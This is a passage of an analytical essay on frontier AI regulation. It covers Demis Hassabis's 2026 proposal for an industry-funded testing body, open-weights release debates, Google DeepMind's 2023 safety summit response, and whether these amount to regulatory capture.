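Hassabis set out his most detailed position so far in an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that a new American standards body should test the most capable models before release, at first by agreement and later as a condition of entering the US market. The tests could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, and supporters of open source would have seats on the board.

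Open models could meet this requirement, and the essay does not mention the one-year delay. Hassabis was nevertheless more alarmed than before. He said that within 18 months open models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He stressed that the big laboratories' closed models would be dangerous too.

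The same test may be much harder for open models to pass. Suppose two developers build equally capable models, and each model would give real help with a pathogen if it did not refuse. The closed developer can show the testers its model's refusals, filters and monitoring, and may well pass. The open model's refusals will last only until somebody trains them out, so a careful tester would have to judge the model without them, and it would fail. Hassabis also wants laboratories to fix critical flaws after release, which an open developer cannot do for copies already downloaded. This is not unfair if the danger is real, but a rule with the same wording for open and closed models could keep open models from the frontier. The essay does not say how the testers should handle the difference.

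Ten days later the industry published its letter on open weights, while the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Google was not among the first 25 signatories. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted Google among the closed-model leaders with most to gain from a crackdown. Within days Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he was "very happy to support this on behalf of Google" (Benzinga, 2026). A later version of the letter lists the company.

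By signing the letter, Google endorsed the claim that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, in the same month that Hassabis warned of dangerous open models no government could control. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and they oppose only prohibition and "premature restrictions", so the letter does not flatly contradict him. They differ from him on timing, because they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Hassabis wants tests that would find the danger before anyone is harmed.

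### Would a delay work?

A year's delay before open release would do much to address LeCun's fear of concentrated power, because the AI assistants he had in mind do not need the newest model. A newspaper or a university could build a good one on last year's. But power would still be less widely spread than he wanted. The leading companies would always be a year ahead in any work that depends on having the best model, including research on the next one, and everyone else would depend on what those companies chose to give away.

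The delay has a more serious weakness as protection, which is that a rival can cut it short. Suppose a laboratory builds a closed model in January that can find serious flaws in common software. If open models trail by a year, defenders have twelve months to find and repair those flaws with it. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally good model in May, they have four months, however long the first laboratory holds back its own. Hassabis's objection to the six-month pause, that only the signatories would stop, applies here too.

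This was no longer hypothetical by July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free, downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones, as Forlini reported. If Google alone waits a year before releasing a model openly, it protects almost nobody, because open models are at most months behind the frontier. A US ban on Chinese models would not do much better, because it would restrict law-abiding businesses without removing the copies criminals already have.

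A delay that bound everyone would need China's agreement. Mallaby returned from eight days there convinced that this agreement was worth seeking, after hearing both academics and company leaders talk about the risk of losing control of AI. He suggested that Britain and other middle powers start the conversation. This is somewhat encouraging, but it falls far short of a government telling its most successful developers to stop publishing.

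Even a universal delay would help more with some dangers than others. Programmers can repair software in a year, but a year does much less against a new pathogen, since people would still be vulnerable to it when the model came out. It may be better to base release on evidence than on a fixed delay, as Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes. The company publishes open models itself and agrees with Hassabis that misuse is a real risk and that release is irreversible. It wants developers to release in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports while defences improve.

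Thinking Machines is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. If a model had never learned how to make a pathogen, removing its refusals would not give it that knowledge, and a bad actor would have to supply it from elsewhere. Such a separation would come closer than anything so far to answering Hassabis's question. The approach looks more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software already has most of the skills needed to break into it.

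## What Google DeepMind asked of governments, and whether it was capture

Google DeepMind published its views on regulation four days before Hassabis spoke to CNBC. In September 2023 the British technology secretary had asked it to describe its approach to seven areas of safety, and it published its answer, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (Google DeepMind, 2023), on 27 October. The company mostly described its own practices, but in the introduction it also made some mild requests of governments.

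Google DeepMind favoured "proportionate and risk-based" governance and praised British officials for trying to address the risks without unnecessarily stifling innovation. In July it had given the US government voluntary safety commitments, as Meta had, and it wanted more developers to do the same as their systems neared the frontier. It promoted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had just founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to identify good practice, advance safety research and share information with governments. It also supported public efforts to develop outside assurance, in which independent experts check a developer's safety work.

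None of these requests was for a binding rule, and the introduction does not call for licences or for limits on open models. But the company expected an "ecosystem of assurance and certification" to develop, and it did not say whether certification should be compulsory. A small developer might have worried about certification, because a certificate required by law is in effect a licence.

The more revealing passages describe Google DeepMind's own plans. The company was building dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do severe harm. They covered biosecurity, cyberattack, manipulation and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help. The company was also exploring a system of risk categories. Before training a model, staff would assign it to a category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, they would watch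 for signs that it was exceeding the forecast. After training, they would apply the category's safeguards, which only an expert committee could relax. For the riskier categories, these could include tight security and tracking a model and its derivatives so that the company could roll them back.

A developer cannot roll back an open model once others have downloaded it. A law that copied this scheme would therefore have kept the riskier models closed, even without mentioning open source. This is the document's best support for LeCun's charge. But Google DeepMind presented the scheme as something it might impose on itself, and thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need it.

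### In Parliament and at Bletchley

Three weeks after the summit, Ghahramani gave the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee a fuller account of the company's views on regulation. He said AI was "too important a technology not to regulate", and also too important not to regulate well. According to the committee's transcript, he wanted rules to vary by sector, so that people who understood transport would regulate self-driving cars, and entertainment would face lighter rules than medicine. He added that existing laws covered many misuses of AI, though AI let bad actors commit them on a larger scale. He welcomed the new AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a valuable outside check.

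Much of this is close to LeCun's position. He accepted rules on products but objected to rules on research, and Ghahramani told the peers that "systems are not models" and that what mattered was the finished system's effect on the public. Andrulis, the founder of the much smaller Aleph Alpha, also wanted regulators to judge each application, and complained that the EU was imposing duties on the makers of general-purpose models. So on ordinary regulation, a large company with closed models and a small European rival asked for much the same thing.

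The summit produced a statement on testing that Meta joined. UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French open-model developer Mistral, alongside ten countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that developers should test frontier models for harmful capabilities before and after deployment, and that governments had a growing role in seeing that outsiders tested them too. Everything was subject to local law, and the governments mostly promised to invest and collaborate. The statement placed no legal duty on companies and gave governments no power to stop a release. Meta and Mistral, two of the most prominent open developers, joined willingly, which makes it harder to see the shared commitment to testing as a trap for such developers.

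Hassabis's own proposals went further, but only in the long run. In his *Guardian* interview that October, he suggested starting with something like the UN's climate panel, which assesses research but has no power over anyone. He hoped this would be followed by an international research centre for AI safety, modelled on CERN, and perhaps one day by a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Only the last would have had any authority over developers. If it inspected the most powerful models, Google DeepMind would have been among the first developers inspected. However, nuclear inspection exists largely to stop dangerous technology from spreading, and open release is one way to spread it.

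### Testing the charge

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more strictly than LeCun's post did, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Neither lobbying alone nor a bad policy that companies did not influence would qualify. LeCun accused Hassabis of *attempting* capture, which is a claim about motive and conduct, not about whether the attempt worked.

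Google had a commercial motive for restricting open models, and Meta had one for keeping them unrestricted. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusations of capture that "seem to serve their own interests", and cite LeCun and Altman as examples. Their caution is a reason to give LeCun's word less weight, but it does not make him wrong, and others can check his accusation against what Google DeepMind did.

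The evidence about conduct is thinner than LeCun's phrase "massive corporate lobbying" suggests. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of those in Washington. In Brussels, companies accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023. These figures, which the paper collects from other studies, clearly show that the industry was lobbying hard, but they combine Google DeepMind's lobbying with Meta's and do not show what anyone asked for.

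Besides lobbying directly, companies can influence policy through agenda-setting, which means shaping what officials think the problem is and what a sensible remedy looks like. Experts on AI policy named it in 15 of the 17 interviews the researchers held early in 2024, which excluded anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. One way to set the agenda is to publish a voluntary safety policy that legislators can later adopt. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

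Google DeepMind's October response fits that description well. The company described an elaborate safety process, asked other developers to make the commitments it had made, and hoped that further practices would become "standards of responsibility". But a company that sincerely believed in its safety process would have written much the same document. The Lords committee also thought capture could happen unintentionally, and in its February 2024 report it recommended stronger safeguards in government against inadvertent capture and groupthink.

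Most of the experts had the opposite worry to LeCun's, that industry would secure rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three raised the effect on competition. One of them thought that AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to care about using regulation against rivals. Another said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. That is a good argument about start-ups that want to train a frontier model from scratch, but a much weaker one about the thousands of businesses and researchers who build on a model that somebody else has paid for. A rule that stopped Meta from releasing a model would hurt them even if their own costs were small.

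Open developers also tried to shape the rules in their favor. Two of the experts independently mentioned Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Opponents feared that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, so Google could have backed it to hold back its open rivals. Instead, Google raised objections, as did Meta and OpenAI, and the governor vetoed the bill. Google's stance is evidence against LeCun's version of capture. It fits better with the experts' version, in which large companies welcome regulation in general but resist the rules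 that would bind them.

The outcome LeCun feared has not happened. Open models remained available after the Bletchley summit, and by July 2026 the best of them rivalled the leading closed ones. In early 2024, most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. This doesn't settle what Hassabis was hoping for in 2023, because an attempt at capture can fail.

### A stock-market regulator for AI

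Hassabis's essay of July 2026 offers a better test, because he finally asked for something binding. He based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by the firms it oversees, that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI version would set benchmarks and classify any model that scored above a threshold as frontier. Developers would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the tests would become compulsory once they had proved reliable. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

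The compulsory stage is effectively a licence. It is the kind that harms small developers least, because Hassabis exempted every model below the threshold. How much the exemption helps them depends on how fast the threshold moves, which he left to the new body to decide.

Suppose the best model scores 100 in the first year, the threshold is 90, and a model scoring 90 can give real help with a cyberattack. A year later the best model scores 120. If the threshold stays at 90, a start-up or open developer that reaches 95 has to go through the full process, although it is well behind the leaders. Within a few years most useful models would need approval, and LeCun's fear would have come true. If the body raises the threshold to 108, the same developer is exempt, but its model is as dangerous as those the body insisted on testing a year earlier. Hassabis wrote that the body should update the benchmarks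 regularly to keep pace with AI's capabilities, which suggests a moving threshold. That would be a strange choice for someone who wanted to shut out smaller rivals, and it would leave untested many of the open models he was worried about.

He had lobbied for the plan. Axios reported that he spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials before he published it, and that he wanted the body running by the end of the year. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, relays a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering just such a body and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop the proposal. It was possible in 2023 to doubt that Hassabis was asking governments for much, but by 2026 he plainly was, though he had published the terms for critics to read.

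### The accusation returns

Critics soon revived the charge of regulatory capture. The investor Naval Ravikant's *Regulatory capture by any other name tastes just as sour…* is a one-line post on X that links to the essay and offers no argument beyond its title. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The exemption only partly answers this argument, because it ends as soon as a small developer becomes good enough to compete.

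Tech Trenches' blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* raises a different objection. The laboratories would pay for their own inspector, and the post argues that this would give them a say in how much the inspector could obstruct them. FINRA's history gives this argument some support. Kahn cites a consultancy's study of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, though the consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that its fines are so low that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

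Both complaints could be true of an industry-funded regulator, even though one predicts that it would be too demanding and the other that it would be too soft. A fine or a month's delay that barely affects Google might ruin a newcomer, so even a lenient regulator can protect the largest firms. Hassabis's main safeguard is the board. He told Axios that he wanted it to have a majority of independent members, including Turing Award winners. That would help if the independent members controlled the budget, but much less if they had to ask the laboratories every year for money and computing power.

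Yoshua Bengio, who shares Hassabis's fears and has no frontier laboratory to protect, wanted a stricter plan. He understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests, but called for a clear route to mandatory ones and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards. His criticism is hard to reconcile with the claim that the plan's strictness revealed an attempt at regulatory capture. The tests would also be voluntary for an indefinite first stage, during which they would not keep competitors out.

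The plan's supporters are mixed evidence of capture. Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it excellent. A sceptic may reasonably suspect that a rule welcomed by rival companies suits them all. But the chief executives of Block and Box, which do not compete at the frontier, also liked it, according to Kahn. So did David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reported. He thought the plan had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

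LeCun does not appear to have answered the July proposal directly. Earlier, in January 2026, he said of rules on research and development that "you create regulatory capture by big tech", in remarks that CFA Institute published. He accepts rules on deployment in principle, and Hassabis's plan includes one, a test that a model must pass before it goes on sale. The plan also includes a coordinated slowdown, which LeCun would surely oppose because it restricts research.

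### The appeals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the leading laboratories spoke about regulation within hours of one another. Google DeepMind's part was much smaller than *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) implied two days later, when it presented the statements as a joint plea from AI's leaders to be stopped. Amodei published an essay suggesting mandatory risk assessments, a government power to block releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's. Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, endorsed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham.

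Burnham had called on nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), adds that he wanted independent experts to be able to test the most powerful models, and had told Britain's AI Security Institute to draw up international standards with the industry. Hassabis replied that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were vital, and that he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". He proposed no new rule. His reply was close to what his company had written in October 2023, when it asked for proportionate governance that did not stifle innovation.

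Sacks again raised the charge of capture, against Amodei. He wrote that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The objection would also apply to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan if its threshold were low enough to cover such models. That stage had not begun. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal for oversight that September, which Hassabis had backed, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord in which the laboratories had agreed to police themselves.
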